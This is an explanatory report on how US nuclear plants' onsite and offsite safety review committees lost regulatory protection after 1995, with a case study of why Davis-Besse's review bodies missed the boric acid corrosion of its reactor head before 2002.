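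At least one plant gave its committee something close to a veto over changes to how the plant approved its procedures. Under a marked-up specification in NRC files, the procedure governing those approvals needed the "concurrence" of both the station's nuclear safety committee and a vice president. The committee could therefore refuse to agree to a weaker approval process, but it could not use this power to block a particular modification.

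The main objection to a veto is that it would blur responsibility for the plant. The technical specifications in another NRC document make the plant manager responsible for the facility's operations and a corporate officer responsible for its overall activities. If a committee vetoed a new type of valve and the old one failed a month later, the manager could say the committee prevented the replacement, and the members could say they rejected one design and never told anyone to keep running with the old valve. The NRC and the company would struggle to decide who should have acted.

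A veto would also not always improve safety. Many modifications replace worn or unreliable equipment, and a committee that can block them may keep a familiar hazard in place because the replacement's risks are harder to assess. Members might also use a veto less freely than they give advice, because blocking a superior's plan takes more courage than calling it unwise. At Limerick and South Texas, the plant manager appointed the members and could presumably replace them. A manager whose plans the committee could block would have a stronger reason to appoint agreeable people.

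These objections are persuasive for an onsite committee, but they do not justify letting the manager go ahead before anyone senior has considered the dispute. A better rule would make a disputed change wait until the executive vice president had read the committee's reasons and decided in writing. One named person would still be responsible, but that person would have less at stake in that week's schedule. Operators would need an exception for emergencies, when waiting could be more dangerous than acting. In the pump example, the wait would probably last a weekend, and the shutdown had twelve days left.

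## How the committee rules moved from the licence to the quality assurance program

A rule that makes a disputed change wait for an executive's decision protects a committee only as long as the company is required to keep the rule. In 1995, the NRC told all licensees how they could move their committee rules from the technical specifications, which only a licence amendment can change, into their quality assurance programs. In 2005, the NRC let one company stop relying on its offsite committees for independent review.

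### An amendment for a job title

Detailed technical specifications caused trouble whenever a company reorganised, because they named posts, departments and reporting lines. In August 1994, the operator of Beaver Valley, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, asked the NRC to replace the title "Vice President, Nuclear Group" with "Senior Vice President, Nuclear Power Division". The duties of the post had not changed. NRC staff accepted the new title a year later, in their *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* of 31 August 1995.

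The executive's new title was a small part of a larger application, so it did not take a year by itself. In the same application, the company asked to remove the fixed intervals for several audits, which deserved more of the NRC's attention. It had also asked for a 25 percent grace period on every audit interval, but withdrew that request in May 1995.

The NRC was under pressure to cut work of this kind. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1994 study that several nuclear companies commissioned from the consultants Towers Perrin. The study found that the NRC's official rules ensured safety, but that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, which diverted resources from safety. Congress was also pressing the agency to give companies more latitude.

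The legal basis for removing text from the technical specifications came from a 1979 case about the Trojan plant in Oregon. An NRC appeal board held that the specifications should be reserved for rigid conditions needed to prevent "an immediate threat to the public health and safety". The NRC adopted this standard in a 1993 policy statement, and in July 1995 it added four related criteria to 10 CFR 50.36. The criteria cover items including instruments that detect damage to the reactor's cooling system and equipment that must work in an accident. They apply to limits on plant operation, but NRC staff used the same reasoning for administrative controls.

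Hardly any committee rule could pass this test. If an offsite board misses a meeting, nobody is in immediate danger, though years of weak review may slowly cause serious harm. The regulation still listed "review and audit" among the required administrative controls. The staff answered that the details could go elsewhere if another regulation adequately controlled changes to them.

### Administrative Letter 95-06

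The NRC sent Administrative Letter 95-06, *Relocation of Technical Specification Administrative Controls Related to Quality Assurance*, to all licensees on 12 December 1995. It imposed no new requirements, and licensees did not have to act on it. It covered four groups of rules that they could move to the quality assurance program.

The letter began with the ISEG, the full-time group of safety engineers required at newer plants. The quality assurance program had to describe the group's functions in about as much detail as the technical specifications had. The NRC added that its review would be simpler if a company moved the text intact.

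Detroit Edison, which ran the Fermi 2 reactor in Michigan, had proposed moving its ISEG rules to the safety analysis report, as had the operator of South Texas. With the rules there, Detroit Edison could probably have cut the group under 10 CFR 50.59 without asking the NRC. Dorman (1996), in *Administrative Letter (AL) 95-06, Relocation of Technical Specifications Administrative Controls*, sent NRC project managers a model evaluation with instructions for the company to use the quality assurance program instead, where the same cut would count as a reduction in commitment and need approval. This protected the groups better but did not make them permanent. Davis-Besse, for example, later lost its group.

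The second group of rules covered reviews and audits, including those for the onsite committee and the offsite board. A company could either move these rules word for word or describe the two bodies and cite an industry standard, such as ANSI N18.7, for any provisions that the standard explicitly duplicated.

A company could also replace fixed audit intervals with a schedule based on performance, and audit a department less often if it was doing well. No interval could exceed two years, the limit in ANSI N18.7.

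The two exceptions were intervals set by regulation, such as those for emergency and security plans, and the fire protection audit that qualified outside consultants carried out every three years. Companies had to keep both, but they could extend the separate annual fire audit to 24 months if good performance justified it. The NRC made no similar exception for outside members of offsite boards, probably because the technical specifications had seldom required any.

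The third group covered the review and approval of procedures. At a minimum, a company had to commit to an accepted standard such as ANSI N18.7 and move any rules of its own that the standard did not duplicate. Dorman's model evaluation contains, in brackets, a question about whether the standard matched Fermi's existing rules one for one and a prediction that the company would have to add some text, at least on temporary changes. Without that text, a plant that only cited the standard might lose a useful detail, such as a deadline for the committee to review a temporary change.

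The last group of rules that companies could move covered which records the ISEG and the review bodies had to produce and, more generally, how long to keep records. If an accepted standard already contained the same requirement, companies only had to cite that standard.

Constellation Energy Nuclear Group's rules, for example, ended up in its *Quality Assurance Topical Report*, where an appendix covers the review functions of the onsite committee, offsite board and ISEG. A company could therefore accept the NRC's offer and still keep all three bodies.

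### Two ways to change a rule

After the move, a company had to follow 10 CFR 50.54(a), the rule on changes to quality assurance programs. The NRC had adopted this control in 1983 because some companies had changed their programs until they no longer met its regulations.

| Step | Licence amendment | Revision under 10 CFR 50.54(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the NRC must approve | Approval is always necessary | The company decides whether the revision reduces its commitments |
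| Public notice | The NRC publishes a notice in the Federal Register | None |
| Views from outside | The public can comment, affected people can request a hearing, and the NRC consults the state | No formal opportunity |
| NRC decision | Staff evaluate the proposal and issue or refuse the amendment | Staff review reductions only |
| Start date | After the NRC issues the amendment | At once, or after approval if it is a reduction |
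| How the NRC learns of it | From the application | From a periodic update, or from the application if it is a reduction |

Suppose a company wants to change how often its offsite board must meet, from every six months to once a year. If the rule is in the technical specifications, the company applies for an amendment and explains its reasons. According to the NRC's *Biweekly Notice* (2005), the Atomic Energy Act requires the agency to publish notice of amendments it has issued or proposes to issue.

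The NRC also makes an initial finding on whether the amendment involves a significant hazard. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2003), it considers whether the change would significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident, create the possibility of a new kind of accident, or significantly reduce a margin of safety. A change to yearly board meetings would probably pass all three tests, because nobody can calculate how a missed meeting affects plant equipment. The NRC could then issue the amendment even if someone had requested a hearing. This limits the public's right to object, although the company would still have to make its proposal in public.

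If the rule is in the quality assurance program, the company compares the new text with the text the NRC has accepted. Cutting the board's meetings from two a year to one is a reduction in commitment, so the company must send the NRC its reasons and wait for approval. If it only wants to rename the board, it can do so immediately and tell the NRC in its next update.

The NRC therefore kept control over real reductions, but outsiders no longer received notice or had a chance to object. That loss was small at Beaver Valley, where nobody commented on the NRC's proposed finding and the state official had nothing to add. It would be larger at a plant with active local critics or a worried state government.

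The company also classifies its own changes. If it mistakes a reduction in its commitments for a harmless edit, the NRC will find out only by reading the periodic update closely.

### The NRC loosens 10 CFR 50.54(a)

The industry was trying to relax this rule before the NRC issued its letter. In June 1995, the Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned the agency to replace the "reduction in commitment" test with the one in 10 CFR 50.59. That test would have let a company change its quality assurance program freely unless the change affected the technical specifications or created an unreviewed safety question.

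According to the NRC's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (1999), the institute estimated that reviews of minor changes cost the industry more than $1 million a year. With a little over 100 reactors running at the time, that is a small saving of about $10,000 per reactor. The institute argued more persuasively that companies sometimes put off improving their programs because approval took so much work.

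The institute and nuclear companies sent eleven letters supporting the petition, and individual citizens, two of whom worked in the nuclear field, sent six opposing it.

The NRC agreed that the existing test was too strict but refused to adopt the one in 10 CFR 50.59. An engineer can work out how a new valve affects the availability of safety equipment, but the NRC knew of no way to do the same for a change in training or responsibilities, and the institute had not proposed one. This reasoning is sound, and it applies equally to committee rules that companies had moved into documents they could change under 10 CFR 50.59.

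From 26 April 1999, the NRC let companies make six kinds of change to their quality assurance programs without prior approval. They could adopt a newer quality standard that the NRC had approved, or use an alternative it had accepted in a safety evaluation for another plant, if the reasons for accepting it also applied to their own. They could replace specific job titles with general ones, use general organisation charts, and delete text that duplicated a standard they had committed to follow. They could also reorganise quality assurance work if the people doing it kept enough authority and enough independence from cost and schedule pressures.

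Most of these changes were minor, like the new title at Beaver Valley. But the one about alternatives lets a company make a reduction without asking the NRC if the NRC has already approved the same reduction for another company in similar circumstances.

The NRC had planned a second round of changes, but participants at a workshop in June 2000 acknowledged that the first round had already greatly reduced their burden. The institute then withdrew the rest of its petition, and the NRC dropped the plan, as its *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (2000) records.

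### The new rules at McGuire

McGuire, a two-reactor plant in North Carolina, moved its review rules a few weeks after the NRC's letter. On 18 January 1996, a compliance employee told holders of the plant's commitments manual to replace certain pages. Duke Power's *McGuire Nuclear Station Selected Licensee Commitments* (1996) included two new sections, on technical reviews and the onsite committee. NRC staff and company managers received copies.

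Duke Power recorded that the technical review rules had been moved out of the technical specifications with the NRC's approval. After the move, it no longer needed a licence amendment to change them and could instead use an internal procedure and an evaluation under 10 CFR 50.59. Three years later, the NRC rejected the 50.59 test for quality assurance programs. Duke Power's quality assurance program still contained a separate commitment to ANSI N18.7, so it could not use the manual to abandon the standard, but the details that the standard left open had much less protection.

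Duke Power did not record where the committee rules came from, and some may have been new. They were looser in several ways than the specifications that other plants had in the early 1990s. South Texas, Peach Bottom and FitzPatrick all limited how many alternates could count towards a quorum. McGuire's quorum was the chair or a designated alternate plus three other members "including alternates". There was no limit on alternates, so four of them could hold a valid meeting. The manual also set no minimum number of meetings, while the four committees described earlier all had to meet monthly.

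The list of required reviews also differed. It left out ordinary modifications to safety equipment, which designated managers could approve after a design review, although the site vice president could send any subject to the committee. In the earlier example of the two cooling pumps, McGuire's committee would have reviewed the identical digital controllers only if someone had chosen to send them there. An independent design reviewer might have found the common software fault, but an operations manager would not necessarily have seen the package.

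McGuire's committee had to review any decision to keep relying on safety equipment that still worked but had deteriorated. This duty is valuable because a plant under pressure to keep running has a reason to accept such equipment. The committee also had to check whether corrective actions after violations and reportable events had worked, which goes further than reading the reports.

Duke Power appears to have wanted its committee to spend less time on routine approvals and more on degraded equipment and repeated problems. That may well have been an improvement, but the company could change these priorities again through its own procedures, without prior NRC approval.

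### Six sites without a required offsite committee

Nuclear Management Company, which ran eight reactors at six sites in the Midwest, went much further. In October 2003 it asked the NRC to approve one quality assurance program for all of them, under which the offsite committees would no longer act as independent review bodies. The company acknowledged that this was a reduction in commitment.

Weinkam (2004), in *Response to NRC Staff Request for Additional Information*, set out the company's case. The requirement dated from a time when the industry was growing quickly and was short of experienced people, but plants now had larger and more experienced staffs. An offsite committee had to meet only twice a year, whereas the onsite committee met much more often and could comment before the plant acted. INPO also reviewed plants and passed on lessons from elsewhere.

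The NRC asked the company nine questions, including whether the onsite committee met the definition of independent review in ANSI N18.7. The standard required reviewers to have no direct responsibility for the work they reviewed, but they could be a standing committee, a department or individual staff. The company answered that most members would have had no direct responsibility for any given item. It added a rule that another member must replace anyone whose responsibility for an item was likely to create a conflict between safety and cost or schedule.

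The company's application had discussed whether the plants would still comply with Appendix B, but the NRC also pointed out that independent review was not an Appendix B requirement. It came from a rule that licensees must be technically qualified. Dorman's 1996 model evaluation had justified moving the review rules partly because the quality assurance program implemented the NRC's regulations on review and audit. That was true of audits, which Appendix B requires, but for the offsite committee the program contained little more than a promise by the company.

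Ruland approved the request on 13 January 2005, more than fourteen months after the company submitted it. The evaluation in *Approval of Nuclear Management Company Request for a Reduction in Commitment* (Ruland, 2005) assigns the committee's work to other people.

| Former task of the offsite committee | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Check safety evaluations of changes to the plant | Onsite committee, before the change |
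| Check changes to procedures described in the safety analysis report | A qualified person other than the writer; the company's Nuclear Oversight department examines a sample |
| Review proposed changes to the licence and technical specifications | Onsite committee |
| Review violations and reportable events | Onsite committee |
| Look for trends that daily observers may miss | The company's review and assessment programs |
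| Review the correction of serious problems | Onsite committee and Nuclear Oversight |
| Review the audit program | Periodic assessments of Nuclear Oversight |

The company had also agreed in November 2004 to carry out at least one special review at each site every year. The review could cover a program, a performance trend or employees' concerns. The reviewers had to be independent of the departments involved, and the company had to bring in outside consultants if its own people lacked the expertise.

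Such a review can examine one subject in more depth than a board with a full agenda can. But plant and corporate managers choose its subject, dates and team. A board can at least raise a subject that managers have not thought of or would prefer to avoid.

Some of the company's reasons were good, especially the value of reviewing a change before the plant makes it, but the onsite committee already did that. The offsite committee used to check the onsite committee's findings afterwards. Under the new program, the onsite committee's own review counted as the independent one. If the onsite committee missed the common fault in the pump controllers, nobody above plant level had to review the evaluation again.

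The onsite committee's rules also became less specific. The quality assurance program required members from five disciplines and limited alternates to a minority of those voting, but left the committee's size, quorum and meeting frequency to company procedures. If the plant manager disagreed with the committee, the committee had to send written notice to site management above the plant manager. Unlike FitzPatrick's rule, the company's text set no deadline for this notice and did not require sending it to an offsite chair.

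*Approval of Nuclear Management Company Quality Assurance Topical Report* (Spaulding, 2005) accepted the rest of the common program in March 2005. The program departed from ANSI N18.7 only on independent review.

The company's proposal changed during the NRC's review. The NRC's questions led the company to add the conflict rule, and the annual reviews followed later in the process. But Ruland noted that other licensees could adopt the alternative under the 1999 rule if the NRC's reasons applied to them. A second company might therefore remove its board's formal role without submitting an application, answering questions or receiving an approval letter.

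### The 2016 bulletin

In 2016 the industry proposed this step to all nuclear companies in the Nuclear Energy Institute's Efficiency Bulletin 16-23. A company would first remove the formal licensing requirement for its offsite committee. In two later phases, it would scale the committee to what was needed to meet INPO's objective CO.4, on corporate independent oversight. The institute wrote that this would let companies plan and target the committee's work more effectively and still give them an accurate picture of their plants' performance.

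A company that followed the bulletin could keep its boards and their outside members, and send those members to the plant that needed them most instead of holding the same two meetings at every site. A companion bulletin on corporate oversight was meant to remove redundant work, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute.

The institute's public summary does not name any company that carried out the plan, and the 1999 rule makes it hard to tell from NRC approvals how many companies did. Nuclear Management Company had taken the first step eleven years earlier, so the bulletin spread an existing idea.

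Palisades was one of the six sites in the 2005 approval, yet it has a board today. A plant can have a board after the NRC stops requiring one, whether because of INPO, the insurers or its owner's judgement. But Palisades is only one plant, and it is going through an unusual restart, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

### Rule revisions in 2025 and 2026

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires the NRC to review all its rules and guidance. By July 2026 the order had led to more than 25 rulemakings, according to Longstreth and colleagues.

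Of these, the proposed alternative to Appendix B is the most relevant to the review committees. It was still pending in late October. Appendix B still required a description of the quality assurance for "managerial and administrative controls", according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations and had last checked them on 26 August.

Because Appendix B never required an offsite board, any effect of the new criteria on the boards is likely to be indirect. A company that adopts the criteria would have to rewrite its quality assurance program, which would be a convenient time to drop an old commitment to ANSI N18.7. Dropping independent review would still count as a reduction in commitment, unless the final rule also changes that test, but the company might be able to rely on the 2005 approval.

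The NRC may also reduce its inspections. Its staff have proposed changes that would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent and have linked them to the executive order. Each plant would keep its two resident inspectors, but some visits by regional teams would be smaller or less frequent, according to the NRC. Companies would still have to correct every failure to comply with the rules. With fewer hours, inspectors would have fewer chances to notice problems that a weak review committee had let pass.

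Longstreth and colleagues want the NRC to work faster, but they prefer narrow adjustments to sweeping change. They warn that too much restructuring could slow the agency down and weaken public confidence in nuclear safety. The same caution is sensible for review bodies, because each relaxation since 1995 was made on the assumption that some other check would remain, and several of those checks are now changing at once.

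### Efficiency and confidentiality

The efficiency argument is strongest for details such as job titles and audit schedules. NRC review of a vice president's new title does not make anyone safer, and a fixed schedule can send auditors to a well-run department while a worse one waits. Some of the time saved can go to real problems.

Using INPO's objective to decide how much oversight a plant needs is a larger step, because INPO does not publish its objectives or its findings on individual plants. When a rule is in the technical specifications, anyone can read how often the board must meet, and the NRC can cite the company if the board meets less often. If the only measure is CO.4, a local resident or state official cannot read the standard, find out whether the plant meets it, or learn that INPO has changed it, and the NRC cannot cite the company for falling short of it.

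The old arrangement was not very open. The public could read the rule requiring a board, but usually not the minutes showing what the board had found. INPO's evaluators can also judge whether a board asks useful questions, which an inspector cannot do by counting members, and companies have a reason to listen to them because INPO influences insurance rates.

But INPO's directors and many offsite board members come from the same industry. If that industry also decides how much outside review is enough, there is less chance that anyone will question its shared assumptions.

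Companies could keep most of the savings even if a public requirement remained. The NRC could ask each company to include in its quality assurance program a short commitment to an independent body, with most of its members from outside the plant, that visits the plant at least once a year and reports to the company's senior executives. Titles, quorums and audit dates could stay in company procedures. Companies that plan to keep a board would lose almost nothing, and the commitment would matter most at companies that do not plan to keep one.

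## What the review bodies at Davis-Besse saw before 2002

A required board is useful only if it can find problems that the plant's managers have missed. Davis-Besse, in Ohio, had an offsite board called the Company Nuclear Review Board, an onsite committee called the Station Review Board, a quality assurance department and, until 2000, an ISEG. While these bodies were reviewing the plant in the late 1990s, acid from a leak was dissolving part of the reactor's steel lid, and none of them stopped it.

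### The hole in the reactor head

The reactor head, the lid of the reactor vessel, is a dome of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel liner. At Davis-Besse, 69 metal tubes called nozzles passed through it, most of them for the mechanisms that move the control rods. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If a nozzle cracks, hot water escapes, turns to steam and leaves the acid on top of the head. Dry acid crystals do little harm to steel, but in tests that imitated a nozzle leak, dissolved acid could remove about four inches of steel a year.

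On 5 March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped to one side. Beside it they found a cavity with a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. The acid had corroded through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel to the liner. In *Confirmatory Action Letter Response*, the plant's vice president, Bergendahl (2002), told the NRC that the liner's measured thickness averaged about 0.3 inches. The liner had been holding back the reactor's full pressure, which it was not designed to do. If it had burst, the reactor would have started losing cooling water. GAO (2004), the audit agency of the US Congress, called the discovery the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

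The head was hard to inspect because a steel structure surrounded it and insulation sat just above it. Staff looked under the insulation by pushing a camera on a pole through small openings at the edge, but they could not get a close view of the centre, where the cavity formed. In March 1990, staff requested a modification to cut several large access openings in the structure. The plant cancelled the request in 1992, on the grounds that cameras were good enough and recent cleaning had gone well. Staff requested the modification again in May 1994, and the managers who chose the work for each shutdown then deferred it at least 11 times.

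### The warning signs

During the 1996 shutdown, an engineer reported boric acid on the reactor vessel head, with rust-coloured deposits at one nozzle, and noted that staff could inspect only 50 to 60 percent of the surface. The report stayed open for nearly three years before the plant closed it, partly on the assumption that dry acid on a hot head would not corrode the steel.

Other signs appeared while the reactor was running. Coolant leakage from unknown sources was normally below 0.1 gallons a minute. It rose as high as 0.8 after October 1998, when the plant changed the discharge piping of some relief valves. After the plant restored the piping in May 1999, the leakage fell, but only to between 0.1 and 0.3, where it stayed until February 2002. This was below the limit in the technical specifications, which made it easier to tolerate.

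Boric acid also collected on the coolers that control the air temperature in the reactor building. Workers had not needed to clean the coolers since February 1992, according to the timeline in *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), by the plant's licensee, the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC). But between November 1998 and May 1999 they had to clean them 17 times with the reactor running, and they cleaned them another 11 times by February 2002. The filters on the building's radiation monitors also clogged. Workers had been replacing them monthly, but at times had to replace them daily.

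In May 1999, the filters began to collect a reddish-brown material. A laboratory identified it as iron oxide, which meant that something made of steel was corroding inside the building. The particles were so fine that they had probably come from a small steam leak.

Plant staff also had recent evidence of the damage boric acid could do. In 1998, acid from a leaking valve dissolved 30 percent of one of the nuts that held the valve together, 93 percent of another and all of a third.

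The table lists the main warning signs and how each review body responded. It draws on the NRC task force's findings, FENOC's timeline and later testimony by FENOC managers.

| Date | Sign or decision | Review body's response | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1996 | Acid left on the head; much of it not inspected | None recorded | Plant restarted |
| Spring 1998 | More acid on the head, much of it red or brown | None recorded | Plant restarted |
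| 1999 | Problems recurring across the plant | Quality assurance criticised the plant's analysis of causes and lack of trending | Very little |
| July 1999 | Iron oxide on the filters | Offsite board heard that cleaning would become less frequent | Nothing recorded |
| August 1999 | Coolant leak still unexplained | ISEG found the plant's response appropriate, but its leak procedure poorly followed | No apparent improvement |
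| Before April 2000 | Proposal to delay the access openings again | ISEG was uneasy but agreed | No openings |
| April 2000 | Large rust-coloured deposits; incomplete cleaning | Quality assurance praised the cleaning | Plant restarted |
| 2000 | Company disbanded ISEG | Quality assurance took over its work | One fewer review body |
| 2001 | Air coolers still fouling | Offsite board attributed this to an active coolant leak | Nothing recorded; staff already knew |
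| Autumn 2001 | NRC asked about cracked nozzles | No recorded review by the onsite committee | Plant ran until February 2002 |

### The offsite board heard a reassuring explanation

FENOC's timeline has one entry about the offsite board. In July 1999, the board was told that the plant could run longer between cleanings because the level of Magnaflux was falling. Inspectors use Magnaflux, an iron-based powder, to reveal cracks in metal, and the plant blamed it for the iron oxide on the filters. If the explanation was right, the rust was left over from old inspections and would eventually disappear.

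The air coolers needed cleaning less often after the plant restored the relief valve piping, so the forecast was partly correct, which may have made the explanation more convincing. But in November 1999 an independent laboratory concluded that the particles probably came from a steam source. The timeline doesn't record anyone taking this result back to the board.

In 2001 the board correctly said that an active coolant leak was fouling the air coolers, but the task force gave it little credit because the staff already knew. The difficulty was locating the leak. The plant had suspected the relief valves, but it had restored their piping in 1999. It also suspected the flanges, the bolted joints above the head where the control rod mechanisms are attached, but an inspection that year had found none leaking. An engineer wrote in a 2000 report that the lack of clear evidence of a flange leak made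 a leaking nozzle more likely. The plant closed the report without addressing this point.

A board that met twice a year would not have seen every such report, but it could have asked the plant to list the possible sources of the leak and show how it had ruled each one out. The task force's account contains no such request and no deadline for finding the leak. Some reviewers from outside the company also noted the plant's long history of leaks but did not connect the signs either.

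The board's schedule was another weakness. According to an NRC transcript, Lew Myers, FENOC's chief operating officer, told the agency in August 2002 that the board met routinely but not usually at the plant during shutdowns, when everyone was too busy. But workers could inspect and clean the head properly only during a shutdown. Myers thought few other companies brought their boards in at such times, so this schedule may have been fairly typical.

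### ISEG became more independent and less critical

Davis-Besse set up its independent safety engineering group (ISEG) after a loss of feedwater in 1985. The group first reported to the nuclear engineering manager, so it worked for one of the departments whose decisions it might need to criticise. In 1993, the company moved it under the director of nuclear assurance, which seemed to make it more independent.

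The group's influence seems to have declined anyway. Mario DeStefano, a FENOC quality assurance supervisor on the company's investigation team, said that ISEG had made a difference in earlier years but that its reviews from the mid to late 1990s had agreed with the station. His team had found only a few documents from the group, so the sample is limited.

One of the group's reviews, dated 16 August 1999, covered the search for the coolant leak. The engineers concluded that the plant's overall response was appropriate, but found that nobody had really taken responsibility for the leak management procedure and that the plant had probably put the leak in the wrong action category. The task force could not find any improvement that resulted from these useful criticisms. During the next shutdown, the plant searched for leaks less thoroughly than before.

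Shortly before the April 2000 shutdown, the plant asked ISEG whether it could delay the access openings until the fourteenth refuelling shutdown, around 2004. ISEG's engineers asked whether the plant was sure it could not do the work in the twelfth or thirteenth, then agreed that it did not have to be done immediately. When DeStefano described this exchange, Jack Grobe, who chaired the NRC's oversight panel for the plant, said that even ISEG had a production focus. That may be a little harsh, since the engineers did press for an earlier date. But they had no output targets, and they were better placed than almost anyone else at the plant to insist on the earlier date.

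The task force, which interviewed former members, found that the company disbanded the group in 2000 and gave its work to quality assurance. Steve Loehlein, the leader of FENOC's investigation, seemed to give an earlier date at the August 2002 meeting. When an NRC official asked about ISEG, he answered, "That was in 1987, I think," and added only that the plant no longer had one. The group cannot have ended in 1987, because it wrote a memorandum in August 1999 and DeStefano described its work just before the 2000 shutdown. Loehlein, who normally worked at another plant, may have been thinking of when it began.

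### Quality assurance praised cleaning it had not seen

In April 2000, staff put a camera under the insulation and found so much boric acid that they talked about "mountains" of it. The camera got stuck in the deposits, which in places filled the gap between the head and the insulation. Rust-coloured material had flowed out through the openings onto the rim of the head.

Workers washed the head with heated water under pressure. They removed the equipment after the first day without consulting the engineer leading the job, and moved the head back to the reactor the same day, as scheduled. Deposits remained near the centre. The task force found no sign that anyone had inspected that area for corrosion after the wash.

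The quality assurance audit of the shutdown listed aggressive cleaning of the reactor vessel head as a strength. The auditors wrote that the engineers had shown "noteworthy persistence" in making sure the head was thoroughly clean. The auditors later told the task force that they had based this on the plant's own report of the problem and had not looked at the head, watched the work or viewed the videotapes.

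NRC investigators examined an allegation that someone had deliberately recorded the audit inaccurately, but did not substantiate it. They did conclude that a former system engineer had deliberately failed to give an accurate or complete account of the head's condition after cleaning. Their August 2003 report is an exhibit to *David Geisen's Motion to Compel the Production* (Geisen, 2006). Geisen, a former Davis-Besse engineering manager, was contesting an NRC order barring him from nuclear work for five years.

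The auditors therefore relied on the records of the people they were checking. An auditor who watched the tapes for an hour would have seen the remaining deposits. The audit also did some harm, because anyone who later doubted the cleaning would have found an independent report confirming it.

The department did better work in 1999, when it told senior managers that the plant was poor at finding the root causes of its problems, had the same problems repeatedly and did not track trends. This accurately described how the plant was dealing with the leak. Myers acknowledged that the senior team "didn't do much with that".

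### The onsite committee and the letters to the NRC

The role of the Station Review Board is the least well documented. The board appears in the 2003 investigation report's organisation chart for the dispute over the access openings, with a former assistant plant manager named for 1996 to 1998. But the minutes that the investigators examined came from the Project Review Committee and the Work Scope Committee, which kept postponing the modification.

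The usual rules for onsite committees may explain why the board appears so rarely. The rules covered changes that affected nuclear safety, which might have included cutting the openings, but not decisions to postpone a change. A committee with those duties could have avoided the subject 11 times, unless its members raised it as a hazard themselves.

Davis-Besse also lacked the safety evaluations under 10 CFR 50.59 that normally bring a subject before an onsite committee. FENOC found that the plant had gradually relaxed its rules on when an issue needed a detailed safety analysis. In later years, the plant did not apply the process to the air coolers, the clogged filters or the acid on the head. In May 1998, it had also restarted without a safety evaluation while the valve that later lost its nuts was leaking.

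In the spring of 2001, the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several of its nozzles, which could make a nozzle break off. In August the NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01, which recommended that the plants most at risk, including Davis-Besse, inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FENOC's *Response to NRC Bulletin 2001-01 for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* set out a plan to inspect them during the plant's spring 2002 shutdown instead.

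The company sent further letters on 17 and 30 October and met NRC staff on 24 October to discuss the delay, as the NRC's *Meeting Summary of October 24, 2001* (2001) records. The NRC began preparing an order to shut the reactor down by the end of the year. On 28 November, the company promised to shut it down on 16 February 2002, according to the NRC's *Status of the Staff's Review*, and the NRC accepted this.

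The 2003 investigators concluded that FENOC employees had conspired to give the NRC incomplete or inaccurate information in the letters of September and October and in two oral presentations. The company later accepted responsibility and, in an agreement with the Department of Justice, admitted that the department could prove FENOC employees had knowingly made false representations between 3 September and 28 November 2001.

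There is no good evidence that the Station Review Board reviewed these letters. The investigators listed drafts, emails, meeting notes and interviews as their evidence about the letters. The 17 October letter went through about eight drafts in a week. No board minutes appear in the headings of the released report, although the NRC removed some passages before releasing it. Replies to NRC bulletins were not on the usual list of subjects for an onsite committee, so the company may not have been required to send the letters to the board.

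The company was asking to keep running the reactor past a date the NRC had recommended on safety grounds, and it based its case partly on past inspections of the reactor head. An onsite committee that compared the company's letters with the 2000 videotapes could have seen that the account of those inspections was unreliable, but one that read only the letters would probably have approved them.

### Why the reviewers missed it

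After more than 120 interviews and a review of about 700 documents, FENOC's investigators blamed management's focus on production and a habit of doing the minimum that regulations required. The evidence from the 2000 shutdown supports them. One manager told the task force that the schedule had influenced the decision not to clean the head completely, and the plant routinely restarted with valves and flanges known to be leaking. This explanation accounts well for the managers' decisions but less well for the offsite board, whose members did not have to meet the shutdown schedule.

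The investigators also noted that bonuses for senior managers rewarded production more than safety. They listed this as an observation, not a root cause, and gave no amounts. The bonuses may have strengthened the focus on production, but there is no evidence that they determined the outcome of any particular decision about the reactor vessel head.

Staffing is a stronger explanation. The number of engineers fell from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001, and the engineering budget fell by almost 60 percent after inflation. By the end, 11 of the 21 system engineers had less than three years' experience in the job. Three different engineers had been responsible for the reactor coolant system since 1995, so nobody could easily compare the head in 2000 with what they had seen in 1996. Staff also told the task force that they did not always report problems, because the person who reported one often had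 to fix it. The task force did not study the effects of the cuts in detail, but the cuts probably made the plant reports that reviewers relied on fewer and less detailed.

Much of the information about the leak sounded less serious by the time it reached a reviewer. The offsite board heard about Magnaflux, and the auditors read that the reactor vessel head was clean. FENOC examined 22 reports on the leak and related problems and found that the plant had put them in low categories that did not require a root cause analysis. The board that reviewed the plant's corrective actions met about once a month and mostly considered higher categories, so it would have missed many of these reports. The equivalent board at the company's Beaver Valley plant met weekly and also read many of the minor reports.

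The task force learned that a worker or engineer had apparently raised a concern about how thoroughly the plant had cleaned the reactor head in 2000. The program for employees' safety concerns should have handled it, but the person running the program apparently never processed it. Board members might have heard the concern directly if they had interviewed staff privately during the shutdown.

But filtering cannot be the whole explanation, because some people with authority saw the signs. A senior manager watched the videotape showing the reactor head as staff found it in 2000. The NRC's senior resident inspector knew about the deposits at the start of that year's shutdown but did not follow them up or tell a supervisor. An NRC regional branch chief logged the air cooler cleanings and filter changes for about three years. The NRC had no stake in the plant's output, but its regional office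 considered Davis-Besse a good performer and was busy with other plants.

These people shared a mistaken belief, common among reactor operators and at the NRC, that the acid would dry into harmless crystals on a hot head. In 1993, the group of companies that owned reactors of this type warned that a nozzle leak could corrode the head, but predicted that the corrosion would take six years to exceed the safety code's limits. Most of the Davis-Besse engineers and managers the task force interviewed did not know about this warning.

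Davis-Besse staff had drawn the right lesson from the damaged valve by May 2001, when one of the plant's engineers told an industry workshop that people there had failed to recognise red or brown boric acid as a sign of major damage. The final slide read, "May your boric acid always be white!" The acid on the plant's reactor head had been red and brown a year before the workshop.

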